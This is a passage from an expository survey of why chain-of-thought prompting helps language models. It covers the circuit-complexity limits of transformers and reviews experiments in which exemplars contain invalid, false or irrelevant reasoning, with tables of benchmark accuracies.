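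Theorists describe these limits with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates whose inputs and outputs are ones and zeros. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates a signal passes through between input and output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input gets. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the length of the input, for example as its square or cube. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. All of them except NOT can take any number of inputs.

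TC0 includes adding, multiplying and sorting numbers, because MAJORITY gates make it easy to count. It also includes the coin-flip task from Wei and colleagues' experiments. A circuit can count all the flips at once and check whether the total is odd, so it doesn't need to follow the coin through each flip in order.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) gives a standard form of the main theorem. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers and stores its numbers to about log n bits for an input of n tokens, a circuit in TC0 can compute any single forward pass. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results without chain of thought put transformers inside TC0. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) notes that the exact limit depends on modelling choices. For instance, transformers whose attention can pick out only one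 position at a time fall within AC0, a smaller class without MAJORITY gates, and can't solve the coin-flip task for inputs of every length.

### Shuffling five letters

The usual example of a problem that seems to lie outside TC0 is composing a list of permutations of five objects. Suppose that the letters ABCDE stand in a row, and the question gives a list of instructions for rearranging them and asks for the final row:

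| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1. Swap the first two letters | BACDE |
| 2. Move the last letter to the front | EBACD |
| 3. Swap the second and fourth letters | ECABD |
| 4. Reverse the last three letters | ECDBA |

A model that has to answer in one pass can't write down the rows in the right-hand column. The best it can do is combine instructions in parallel. In the first round, it combines instructions 1 and 2, which together turn ABCDE into EBACD. At the same time, it combines instructions 3 and 4, which together would turn ABCDE into ADEBC by keeping the first letter and then taking the fourth, fifth, second and third. In the second round, the model applies that rule to EBACD and gets ECDBA.

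Four instructions take two rounds, and each doubling of the list adds one more, so 1,000 instructions take 10 rounds and a million take 20. If each round needs at least one layer, a network with a fixed number of layers can't handle lists beyond a certain length. Nobody has found a way to do this in a fixed number of rounds, and most complexity theorists believe there isn't one.

If the model can write down the running result, each step is small. It reads the latest row and the next instruction, then writes the new row. There are 120 possible rows and 120 possible instructions, so a table with 14,400 entries would cover every case. A longer list requires the model to write more rows, but it doesn't require a larger table or more layers to look up an entry.

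This seems to be a problem only with five or more objects. The permutations of four or fewer objects form what mathematicians call solvable groups, whose extra structure lets a circuit of fixed depth find the result, much as counting does for the coin.

### An assumption that is still unproved

The pairing method belongs to a class called NC1, whose circuits have gates with at most two inputs and a depth that can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. The five-letter problem is one of the hardest in NC1, so if TC0 contained it, the two classes would be the same. The claim that a single pass can't solve it therefore depends on the conjecture that the classes differ.

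In January 2026, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) described the separation of constant-depth circuits (TC0) from logarithmic-depth circuits (NC1) as widely believed but unproven. It still appears to be unproven in December. AI systems have settled many old questions in complexity theory since January, but this one is not in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists OpenAI's results as of early October. In November, AI-written proofs separated VP from VNP, two classes of polynomials that differ in how hard they are to compute by addition and multiplication. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow wrote that the result gives no technique powerful enough to separate traditional complexity classes, which include TC0 and NC1.

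The conjecture isn't needed for transformers that use less precise numbers. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) assumed that a transformer rounds the result of every operation to a fixed number of bits, as real computers do. They proved that one pass can then solve only problems in AC0. The five-letter problem is provably outside AC0, so these transformers can't solve it at every length without writing steps.

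This version of the limit depends less on assumptions, but it is weaker evidence that a task needs sequential steps. The coin-flip task is also outside AC0, even though a circuit that can count can solve it without working through the flips in order. When Li and colleagues trained small transformers on problems of this type, a single layer was enough to tell whether a total was odd or even. A proof about inputs of unlimited length doesn't rule this out, because a real network only has to handle inputs up to some length.

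### How many steps are enough

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's abilities grow with the number of tokens it writes before answering:

| Tokens written, for an input of n tokens | If n is 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | 10 | Only problems that need very little memory (the class L) |
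| About n | 1,000 | The five-letter problem, and anything else a finite automaton can do |
| About n² | 1,000,000 | Whether one-way links lead from one point in a network to another |
| Any polynomial in n | Depends on the polynomial | Exactly the problems in P |

A finite automaton is a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. For the five-letter problem, the states are the 120 possible rows. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, such as solving systems of linear equations.

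Two general bounds lie behind the table. For t(n) written tokens,

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems a transformer can solve with t(n) tokens. The left side means that the transformer can solve any problem that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. Roughly, each token records what the machine did at one step, and the transformer looks back at those records to recover what is on the machine's tape. The right side means that the transformer can't solve problems that require a Turing machine to use much more than t(n) + log n cells of memory.

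A logarithmic number of tokens adds little computational power. Merrill and Sabharwal couldn't identify any reasoning problem for which it would help, and Li and colleagues proved that it doesn't take their fixed-precision transformers beyond AC0. *LED* (2026) shows that transformers with logarithmic precision likewise stay within TC0. One way to see why is to count the possible chains. If each token is a 0 or a 1, ten tokens allow only 1,024 chains, so a circuit can examine all of them in parallel, find the one the model would have written, and read off the answer. With 1,000 tokens, there are far too many chains for this to work.

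The proofs of what transformers *can* do rely on some idealised assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal let numerical precision grow with the logarithm of the total length. They also assume that each attention head averages evenly over the tokens it selects and can't attend to the current token, and that each layer can rescale a chosen part of its input. The upper limits hold with or without these assumptions about attention and rescaling.

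Li and colleagues used a different construction to prove that a transformer with fixed precision can use T tokens to solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. In effect, each token records the output of one gate. The vectors that represent the tokens must grow with the logarithm of the input's length. A polynomial number of tokens is then enough for any circuit of polynomial size.

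Feng, Zhang and colleagues had reached a narrower result earlier in 2023, in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*. They studied arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations, both modulo a fixed prime. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer with logarithmic precision and a fixed number of layers can answer these problems directly only if its size grows faster than any polynomial in the problem's length. A transformer of constant size can solve them if it writes out the steps.

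### More width or more depth

A longer output can add computation in two ways. Each extra token adds parallel width by giving the model another position at which to compute in every layer. A token can also add serial depth by carrying a result from the last layer of one pass back to the first layer of the next, so the model can perform more steps in sequence.

Suppose a model with 96 layers writes 20 tokens between the question and its answer. If all 20 are dots, the model performs 20 × 96 = 1,920 additional layer computations. But the dots can't carry results back to the first layer, because they are the same whatever the model has computed. Computation at later tokens can use results from the dots only in higher layers, so the longest chain of dependent computations is still 96 layers. If the 20 tokens are intermediate results, the chain can run through 21 passes, or 2,016 layers.

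In the five-letter problem, dots would give the model more room to combine pairs of instructions in the same round, but they wouldn't reduce the number of rounds. To get the benefit of depth, the model has to write the rows, or something it can recover them from.

In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers with a polynomial number of padding tokens, such as dots, can solve exactly the problems in TC0 (strictly, the version of TC0 in which one simple rule generates the circuits for all input lengths). Their assumptions were similar to their earlier ones. Theorists already knew that a single pass can't go beyond TC0, but not that padding lets a transformer reach all of it. Padding could help with problems that have many small, independent parts. For example, to check whether any three of 100 numbers add up to zero, a model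 may have to consider 161,700 combinations, but it can consider them all at once.

Padding therefore can't replace written steps on the five-letter problem unless TC0 and NC1 are the same. In the same paper, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that padding becomes more powerful if the network also repeats some of its layers more times for longer inputs. Repetition adds depth without written tokens, so the limit comes from the fixed number of layers, not the lack of words. Experiments with meaningless tokens test whether language models actually use padding.

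The argument from depth brings the extra-computation view close to the easier-steps view, because both now require tokens with useful content. The two views still differ about why a direct answer is hard. In Prystawski and colleagues' experiment, it was hard because the training data never showed the two variables together. The same kind of model learned to answer directly when it saw all the variables, so it must have had enough layers. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the problem was instead a lack of layers. Their transformers had plenty of training data on composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits, all of which seem to require doing one step after another. Without written steps, the transformers needed a great many layers or failed altogether, but with steps they succeeded once they had a few layers, which gaps in the data can't easily explain.

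### What exemplars can add

A long prompt full of exemplars gives a model more tokens to process, but none of that processing can depend on the question that follows the exemplars. In a model that reads from left to right, a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. The model therefore processes an exemplar about Roger's tennis balls in exactly the same way whatever the question is. Companies that run language models rely on this when they store the processed form of a long prompt and reuse it with many questions.

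The model can draw on the exemplars as it processes the question, so it can still learn from them what to do with the question. Exemplars can also contain useful general information, such as the number for each letter in Prabhakar and colleagues' cipher. But the number of layers between the question and an immediate answer is the same whether the prompt has eight exemplars or none. Exemplars can add computation about the question only by getting the model to write more after it.

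That fits Kojima and colleagues' results on GSM8K, where eight exemplars without rationales made the prompt much longer but helped far less than one sentence that got the model to write steps. These results count against the idea that prompt length itself matters, but they don't show that the model lacked computation, because the other views can explain them too.

The argument depends on the exemplars coming before the question. If they came after it, the model could compute something about the question while processing them. This would add only width, since the words of the exemplars are fixed in advance and can't carry the model's results. Comparing the two orders would be a fair test of whether width helps, although the unusual order might also hurt performance. The argument doesn't apply to models in which every prompt token can attend to every other.

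Exemplars can also show the model which values to write down. For the five-letter problem, a good exemplar would give the full row after each instruction. Another might say only "first instruction done, second instruction done" and so on, then give the final row. A model that copied this pattern could write just as many tokens, but it would gain no useful depth because none of the tokens before the final row would record the arrangement of the letters. An exemplar that tracked only the letter A would be enough if the question asked where A ended up, but not if it asked for the whole row.

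So this view has to be combined with one of the others to explain what exemplars do. The format view offers an explanation of why the model writes at length. If depth is what matters, the exemplars or the model's own training must also lead it to write the right intermediate values. The theorems don't involve exemplars, and they apply equally to a model that writes steps because of an instruction alone.

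### From theorems to language models

A network may not learn everything it can express. To prove that transformers can solve a problem, a theorist chooses the weights by hand, and nothing guarantees that training would find them. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, But Only With the Right Data* includes a condition in its title that the expressivity theorems don't have. Li and colleagues' experiments show that small transformers can learn to use written steps on such problems, but only after training on large amounts of synthetic data for those tasks. The language models of 2022 had trained mostly on ordinary text instead.

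The gap between what a transformer can express and what it learns also weakens this view's explanation of why models fail without steps. Quanta Magazine mentions that models often get the sum of two large numbers wrong. But addition is in TC0, so a transformer could in principle add numbers of any length in one pass. A model that gets such sums wrong has probably learned an unreliable method. Written steps may then help by letting it use a method it has learned better, which is closer to the easier-steps view.

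The impossibility results also concern perfect performance on inputs of every length. Daniel Hsu, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine that a transformer might handle special cases of a hard problem "just fine". Even for the five-letter problem, if a network needed three layers for each round of pairing, 96 layers would be enough for 32 rounds, or a list of about four billion instructions. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a language model fails on a list of 50.

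This matters most for the benchmarks in the chain-of-thought experiments. GSM8K problems take between two and eight steps, and the cafeteria problem takes two. GPT-3's 96 layers should be enough for two small sums in a row, so the proofs don't explain why the model would need to write out intermediate steps.

This objection leaves open a practical version of the view, that a trained model may use many layers to read a problem and many more for each calculation, and so run out of layers after only a few steps. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4 did worse on problems with longer chains of dependent calculations. Written steps also helped LaMDA much more on multi-step arithmetic than on one-step problems. But longer problems give a model more chances to make a mistake, and their answers are harder to predict directly. To isolate the effect of depth, an experiment would have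 to compare problems whose calculations depend on one another with problems whose calculations can be done in parallel, keeping the number of calculations and the familiarity of the content the same. If models run out of layers, written steps should help much more on the problems with dependent calculations.

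## Does it matter whether the reasoning in the exemplars is correct?

If models learned how to reason from their exemplars, invalid reasoning in the exemplars should hurt performance badly, perhaps more than removing the rationales would. The format view predicts only a small loss, and so does the task-comprehension view unless the mistakes suggest a different task. On the easier-steps view, the model's own steps must be correct, but the exemplars may only need to get the model to write those steps. The extra-computation view gives no reason for correctness to matter, unless it changes how much the model writes or which intermediate results it writes down.

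Researchers have tested this several times, and their results seem to conflict, partly because the experiments changed different parts of the rationales. A rationale can be wrong in its method, its arithmetic or its final answer.

### Leah's chocolates

Wang and colleagues took the eight GSM8K exemplars that Wei and colleagues had written and rewrote each rationale by hand, keeping the opening facts but making the reasoning that followed invalid. In one exemplar, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid rationale computes 32 + 42 = 74 and then 74 − 35 = 39. The invalid one computes that the sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds the 35 they ate to get 45, and then subtracts 6, a number that appears nowhere in the problem, to get 39.

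When the exemplars contained invalid reasoning, text-davinci-002 scored 39.5%, compared with 48.5% with intact exemplars and 15.4% with standard prompting. It therefore kept 73% of the gain that intact exemplars gave over standard prompting. When its final answer was right, its steps were almost always valid, so it wasn't copying the bad reasoning.

Wang and colleagues' figures suggest a modest systematic difference between the two prompts, although they infer that there is probably none. On 196 of the 800 questions, only one prompt led to the right answer. It was the prompt with intact exemplars on 134 of these and the one with invalid exemplars on 62, a split that would very rarely arise by chance. The types of error were similar, though. In two samples of 20 questions on which the prompts disagreed, calculation mistakes caused 20% of the errors under each prompt, and most of the rest came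 from misreading the question or missing a step.

### Relevance and coherence

The invalid rationales still shared two properties with the valid ones, which Wang and colleagues call relevance and coherence. A rationale is relevant if it uses the numbers in the question and stays on the question's subject. It is coherent if no step depends on a later one. The nonsensical rationale about Leah's chocolates is both relevant and coherent.

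To see how much each property mattered, they went back to the valid rationales and removed one property at a time from the numbers, the words or both. The results for text-davinci-002 on GSM8K were:

| Change to the rationales | Leah's exemplar after the change | Accuracy (%) | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid reasoning | 42 − 32 = 10, 10 + 35 = 45, 45 − 6 = 39 | 39.5 | 73% |
| Numbers out of order | Leah starts with 32 + 42 = 74 chocolates | 35.8 | 62% |
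| Irrelevant words | Leah's numbers, in a story about Patricia's hair | 32.8 | 53% |
| Irrelevant numbers | 19 + 31 = 50 chocolates | 27.5 | 37% |
| Words out of order | The eating comes before the starting amounts | 25.8 | 31% |
| Both out of order | They eat 32 + 42 = 74 and have 32 left | 23.1 | 23% |
| Both irrelevant | Patricia's hair, with 19 + 31 = 50 inches | 11.0 | −13% |

Each of these changes did more harm than invalid reasoning. The model did worse with completely irrelevant rationales than with none, apparently because it imitated them. Wang and colleagues read 20 of its outputs and found that 15 were about something other than the question, often cats and dogs or passengers on buses. When the words in the rationales were out of order, 14 of 20 outputs were out of order too.

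Changing the numbers also changes the final answer, so Leah's exemplar ends with 21 instead of 39, and some of the loss could come from the wrong answers. But the story about Patricia's hair with Leah's original numbers still ends with 39, and exemplars altered this way lost almost half the gain.

Wang and colleagues ran the same tests on three other models. The GSM8K results, in per cent correct, were:

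| Prompt | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 21.8 |
| Intact rationales | 48.5 | 54.5 | 37.0 | 63.8 |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5 | 51.5 | 31.8 | 64.4 |
| Incoherent | 23.1 | 31.0 | 24.1 | 64.2 |
| Irrelevant | 11.0 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 64.5 |

Exemplars with invalid reasoning kept 92% of the gain in text-davinci-003 and 76% in PaLM, which had no instruction tuning. The content of the rationales didn't seem to matter for Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM whose further training included written solutions to arithmetic problems. It scored 21.8% without rationales and about 64% with any of them, even those on unrelated subjects such as a stranger's hair. This is probably the best evidence in these experiments that exemplars can merely trigger something a model already does.

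The results were similar on Bamboogle, a set of 125 two-step factual questions. Wang and colleagues scored each answer by how many words it shared with the correct one. Text-davinci-002 scored 20.6 with standard prompting, 45.2 with intact rationales and 39.4 with invalid ones, so the invalid rationales kept 76% of the gain. Two of the four invalid exemplars also ended in the wrong answer, including one that attributed Gianni Versace's death to intoxication when he was in fact shot.

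### Invalid reasoning on harder tasks

Critics objected that these experiments covered only a few, fairly easy tasks. So in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) tested exemplars with invalid reasoning on all 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, using three exemplars and about 200 to 250 questions per task. They had the resources to test only one model, and chose Codex.

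Schaeffer and colleagues' invalid rationales all reached the right answer. One exemplar says that tomorrow is 12 November 2019 and asks for the date a year before today. The rationale wrongly concludes that today is 12 November 2018, then gives the correct answer, 11 November 2018. Averaged over the 23 tasks, Codex did best with valid reasoning, slightly worse with invalid reasoning, and worst with answers alone. The paper plots these averages without listing them, so it is hard to say exactly what share of the gain over answers alone remained when the reasoning was invalid.

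The results also varied widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. Rationales helped Codex mainly on algorithmic tasks, such as evaluating logical expressions. On tasks about ordinary language they helped little or hurt, so there was little gain for invalid reasoning to reduce. On some tasks, invalid exemplars led to better results than valid ones.

Some of the invalid exemplars also contained good advice. The one for logical expressions begins with "Let's think step by step" and correctly states the order of operations. It then claims that "not not True" means "not True" because English doesn't allow multiple negatives. The step-by-step instruction alone can produce much of the usual gain, so these exemplars were a fairly weak test of invalid reasoning.

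While writing their prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues found errors in the published exemplars for three of the tasks. One gave the product of −61 and −3 as 123 instead of 183. Another put someone in the wrong place after a series of moves, and the third only misspelled a name. The researchers who had written the exemplars confirmed the mistakes. The original prompts had worked well despite these errors, but a few isolated errors are a much smaller problem than reasoning that is wrong throughout.

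### False sums and missing values

Ye, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They kept the method in each rationale but changed its intermediate values. In their false version of Leah's exemplar, 32 + 42 = 62 and 62 − 35 = 27, so the answer is 27. In another version, they deleted the total after "32 + 42 =" but kept the correct final answer, 39.

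They used four large models: OPT and the original GPT-3, which are base models, and two instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3. The GSM8K results, in per cent correct, were:

| Rationales | OPT | GPT-3 | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard prompting) | 5.5 | 7.5 | 11.0 | 26.5 |
| Intact | 32.5 | 26.0 | 25.0 | 57.5 |
| False sums and wrong answers | 18.5 | 17.0 | 10.0 | 16.5 |
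| Intermediate total missing | 19.0 | 21.0 | 12.5 | 29.5 |
| All calculations missing | 10.0 | 16.0 | 11.5 | 27.5 |
| Calculations without words | 8.0 | 19.5 | 14.5 | 45.5 |
| Borrowed from other exemplars | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 34.5 |

When the exemplars contained false sums, the two base models kept about half of their gain over standard prompting. The instruction-tuned models lost all of theirs, and text-davinci-002 scored 10 points lower than it did with standard prompting. Deleting a single intermediate total removed 90% of that model's gain, although nothing in those exemplars was false.

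Ye and colleagues conclude that models do rely on the calculations in their exemplars, but they found that false exemplars did much less harm on easier tasks. In one of these tasks, the model had to join the last letters of two words. The false exemplars gave "y" as the last letter of "Bill", "e" as the last letter of "Gates" and "ye" as the answer. Text-davinci-002 scored 99.5% with these exemplars, 100% with correct ones and 16% with no rationales. Wang and colleagues likewise suggest that flawed exemplars matter less when a model already knows more about the task.

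### Why the two studies disagree

On GSM8K, text-davinci-002 scored 39.5% with Wang and colleagues' invalid rationales and 16.5% with Ye and colleagues' false ones, though both groups started from Wei and colleagues' exemplars. Sampling error can't account for the 23-point gap. Ye and colleagues' accuracies are all multiples of half a point, which suggests that they used 200 questions, and each accuracy would then have a standard error of about three points.

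Their baselines also differ. Ye and colleagues report 26.5% for standard prompting and 57.5% for intact exemplars, 11 and 9 points above Wang and colleagues' figures. Kojima and colleagues' results for the same model, 15.6% and 48.7%, are much closer to Wang and colleagues'. Ye and colleagues also report 48.8% in another experiment, which used correct exemplars drawn at random from the training set. Their 200 questions may have been easier than average, or their prompt layout may have helped. But either should also have raised the score for exemplars with false sums, so the difference in baselines makes the disagreement harder to explain.

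The most likely explanation is the content of the rationales. These are the calculations in Leah's exemplar:

| Version | Calculations | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 32 + 42 = 74, 74 − 35 = 39 | 39 |
| Wang and colleagues, invalid | 42 − 32 = 10, 10 + 35 = 45, 45 − 6 = 39 | 39 |
| Ye and colleagues, false | 32 + 42 = 62, 62 − 35 = 27 | 27 |

Wang and colleagues' version uses the wrong method, but its arithmetic and final answer are right. Their whole prompt follows this pattern, with every sum correct and only one of the eight final answers wrong. Ye and colleagues' version uses the right method but has a false sum and a wrong answer. Both groups describe their exemplars as wrong, but the two versions share almost no mistakes.

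It is less clear which difference matters. Wrong answers alone are probably not enough to remove most of the gain. Half of the invalid Bamboogle exemplars had wrong answers, and most of the gain remained, although Bamboogle is a different task. Ye and colleagues' borrowed rationales were also wrong for the questions they followed. With them, text-davinci-002 scored 34.5%, twice its score with false sums.

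False sums alone may not hurt performance much either. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh found that wrong equations, such as 5 + 4 = 7, did little harm to PaLM, Codex or an instruction-tuned GPT-3. They describe changing only the equations, so the final answers in their exemplars may have stayed right. If so, each exemplar would have looked like a correct solution with a slip in it. In Ye and colleagues' prompt, the mistake carries through to the answer, so the exemplars consistently show wrong solutions. This difference could explain the conflicting results, but that is a guess. Testing it would require varying the method, the sums and the final answers separately, with one model and one set of questions.

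The missing totals need a different explanation, because those exemplars contained no false sums and ended in the right answer. Perhaps the model copies the way its exemplars handle intermediate values. If they leave out the total, it may leave out its own totals and have to predict the answer without the written steps. Incorrect sums in the exemplars may likewise make its own sums worse. Wang and colleagues' exemplars always complete their calculations correctly, so a model that copied this would do well if it could choose the right calculations itself. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's result still doesn't fit this explanation well, since their wrong equations should also have made the model's sums worse.

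The result for calculations without words fits this account. Ye and colleagues kept the calculations separate and showed each intermediate result, and text-davinci-002 kept 61% of the gain with them. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's bare equations, which packed a whole problem into one line, had not helped PaLM 62B at all.

### How many wrong exemplars it takes

The number of flawed exemplars also matters. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* separately tested making only the final answer wrong and making only the rationale wrong, for example by swapping plus and minus signs. It used open models such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. Neither change made much difference with four or five exemplars, but with 40, each roughly halved accuracy on GSM8K and on questions about dates.

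The pattern was different when the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up. Even large numbers of false rationales did little harm. Wrong answers did the most harm, because the model learned to give the opposite of the correct answer. That rule is easy to pick up when there are only two possible answers, whereas a random wrong number in an arithmetic exemplar doesn't suggest any such rule.

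This is roughly what one would expect if models infer the task from their exemplars, as in Xie and colleagues' theory. In an invented example, suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the task is to give flawed solutions, and each flawed exemplar doubles those odds. The probability is about 3% after five exemplars, about 20% after eight, and just over half after ten. After 40, it is almost certain. Real accuracy fell more gradually, but the example shows why an experiment with four or five exemplars can miss an effect that is large with 40.

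Training on flawed reasoning gives mixed results too. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that corrupting 70% of the digits in a model's training examples lowered its average accuracy by only 4.3 points, to 62%, while shuffling or deleting steps did far more harm. But in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), accuracy fell by 12.0 and 12.8 points in two tests where half of the training examples contained reasoning that led to a wrong answer. Training changes a model's weights, so neither result is strong direct evidence about exemplars in a prompt.

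### Wrong rationales labelled as wrong

A wrong rationale may be useful if it is labelled as wrong. In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo four exemplars, each with a correct explanation followed by one labelled as wrong. In one exemplar, James writes a 3-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the correct explanation calculates that he writes 624 pages a year. The wrong one puts the same calculations in the wrong places, so that he writes each friend 624 pages a week and only 12 pages a year.

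They tried the types of error that Wang and colleagues had defined. The results, in per cent correct, were:

| Wrong explanation added to each exemplar | GSM8K | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary chain of thought) | 69.2 | 40.8 |
| Invalid reasoning | 76.0 | 45.6 |
| Numbers or names out of order | 79.6 | 53.6 |
| Words out of order | 78.8 | 52.8 |
| Irrelevant numbers or names | 79.8 | 48.8 |
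| Irrelevant words | 80.2 | 49.6 |

They then wrote a program that generates wrong explanations by shuffling the numbers and names in correct ones. With these, accuracy rose on all seven benchmarks they tried, by between 4 and 16 points. On GSM8K it rose from 69.2% to 79.0%.

Chia and colleagues suggest that the model learns which mistakes to avoid. That is possible, but the results don't fit this explanation very well. Of the flawed explanations, the invalid reasoning is closest to a mistake that a model might really make, yet it helped least on both benchmarks. An explanation about the wrong subject helped at least as much as any other on GSM8K, though few models would need to learn to avoid that mistake.

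Chia and colleagues also left out an important control, exemplars with a second correct explanation instead of a wrong one. Contrastive exemplars contain twice as many explanations as ordinary ones, so the extra explanation may itself have helped. Their ordinary chain-of-thought prompt was also rather weak. It did worse than standard prompting on three of the seven benchmarks, for example 70.8% against 75.8% on ASDiv, so some of the improvement may have come from fixing whatever was wrong with that prompt.

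### Correct exemplars that lower accuracy

An exemplar can also do harm when everything in it is correct. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, distinguish between an exemplar's correctness and its utility. An exemplar is correct if its answer is right for its question. Its utility depends on the rest of the prompt and on the questions the model will face:

utility = (error rate without the exemplar) − (error rate with it)

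A correct exemplar can make a model perform worse. To look for such cases, Qiu and colleagues changed the questions in the exemplars but kept the rationales, the answers and the test questions the same. In arithmetic, they added irrelevant numbers. For example, a question about adding 7 marbles to 4 might also give the marbles' weight. In logic, they added irrelevant facts and shuffled the premises.

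The test used 16 exemplars for arithmetic and covered three Llama-2 models. On the harder problems, changing all the exemplars lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 50.5% to 28.2%. Accuracy rose from 55.9% to 56.1% for the 13-billion-parameter model and from 53.4% to 55.9% for the 70-billion-parameter model. On the simpler problems, the largest model's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 67.1% while the middle one's rose slightly, so model size alone doesn't explain the differences.

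The logic test used eight exemplars and included newer models. These are some of the results on its hardest questions, in per cent correct:

| Model | No exemplars | Original exemplars | All exemplars changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0 | 57.8 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.3 | 75.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.5 | 74.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.3 | 75.2 | 71.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 84.6 |
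| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0 | 87.1 | 86.6 |

Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse with the changed exemplars than with none. The other Llama and Qwen models still benefited from them, but most benefited less than they had from the original exemplars. The change barely affected the two newest models in the table, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B. Gemma had no gain for the change to reduce, since even the original exemplars slightly lowered its accuracy. On the easiest questions, the change made almost no difference to any model.

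Qiu and colleagues argue that a model uses its exemplars to infer the task, what kind of question to expect and which details matter. In their view, exemplars full of distractions mislead it about questions that have none. Some evidence comes from an experiment on judging the sentiment of film reviews, in which they edited the exemplars' sentences to reverse their meaning, often by adding a negation, and corrected the labels to match. This lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on ordinary reviews from 100% to 56.9%, but raised it from 48.0% to 88.7% on reviews edited in the same way. The smallest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models, however, did worse on both sets with the edited exemplars.

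They ran that check only on sentiment, where the exemplars had no rationales, so the finding may not explain the results in arithmetic and logic. Correct exemplars can also fail for other reasons. *From Harm to Help* reports that reasoning-trained models sometimes failed to apply a useful idea from an exemplar to a new problem.

### What each view can explain

Wang and colleagues point out that if one takes the invalid exemplars at face value, the task is to write invalid reasoning, and the model failed at it by reasoning validly. They worry that models may rely too much on what they already know and ignore information in the prompt, including information about the task.

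But invalid exemplars of this type are very hard to imitate. Whoever wrote Leah's rationale knew that the answer was 39 and subtracted 6 to get there. A model with a new question doesn't know the answer, so it can't imitate both the invalid steps and the correct final answer unless it has already solved the problem. Writing about the wrong subject is much easier to imitate, and text-davinci-002 did imitate it.

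Without this, the task-comprehension view would have trouble explaining why the model ignored such a conspicuous feature of its exemplars. The view also explains why accuracy matters more in some tasks than in others. Madaan and colleagues argue that it matters to the extent that it helps show what the task is. False facts in the sports exemplars sharply lowered PaLM 62B's accuracy, for example, while wrong chains of numbers in the sorting exemplars raised its accuracy slightly, from 60.6% to 64.8%. The view has more trouble explaining the effect of leaving out the totals. An exemplar without the total still shows clearly that the task is to solve a word problem, but leaving it out removed nearly all of the gain.

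The weak version of the format view explains the results with invalid reasoning well, especially Flan-PaLM's. It doesn't explain why text-davinci-002 did worse with false sums in its exemplars than with no rationales, since 32 + 42 = 62 has the same form as 32 + 42 = 74. The strong version instead fails to explain the results with invalid reasoning. A model that only imitated its exemplars should have reproduced their invalid reasoning, but the model tested wrote valid steps.

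The easier-steps view explains the missing totals and the success of separate calculations, because both affect whether the model writes down intermediate results. However, Wang and colleagues' invalid rationales divide each problem in the wrong places, and this reduced the 33-point gain by only 9 points. Showing the model where to divide a problem therefore can't account for most of the benefit of exemplars on GSM8K, and the model must have been choosing its own steps.

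The extra-computation view explains little of this if only length matters. The irrelevant rationales were about as long as the intact ones, and the model wrote irrelevant steps of its own, yet its accuracy was 11.0%, compared with 48.5% with the intact rationales. The version based on serial depth can explain the difference, since steps about cats and dogs don't carry forward any results about the question.

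None of these experiments rules out that models can learn to reason from exemplars. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing models on tasks they know less about. Text-davinci-002 could already solve many GSM8K problems when told to think step by step, so it had little need to learn the method from the exemplars. In Stechly and colleagues' Blocksworld experiments, by contrast, GPT-4 did much better when the exemplars contained a method that worked. Replacing that method with an invalid one that still ended in a correct plan would better test whether valid reasoning in the exemplars matters.

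## Can meaningless tokens do the work of written steps?

Written steps give a model both extra tokens and useful content. To separate their effects, experimenters replace the steps with filler tokens, such as dots or counting, which contain nothing relevant to the question. If the model does as well with 50 dots as with 50 tokens of working, it didn't need the content, but if it does no better than when it answers immediately, the extra tokens alone didn't help.

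Dots after the question can add parallel computation but not serial computation, because they can't carry results from one forward pass to the next. If dots don't improve accuracy, that is evidence against the idea that written steps help by adding parallel computation, but it doesn't test whether they help by adding serial computation.

### Dots in the models of 2022 and 2023

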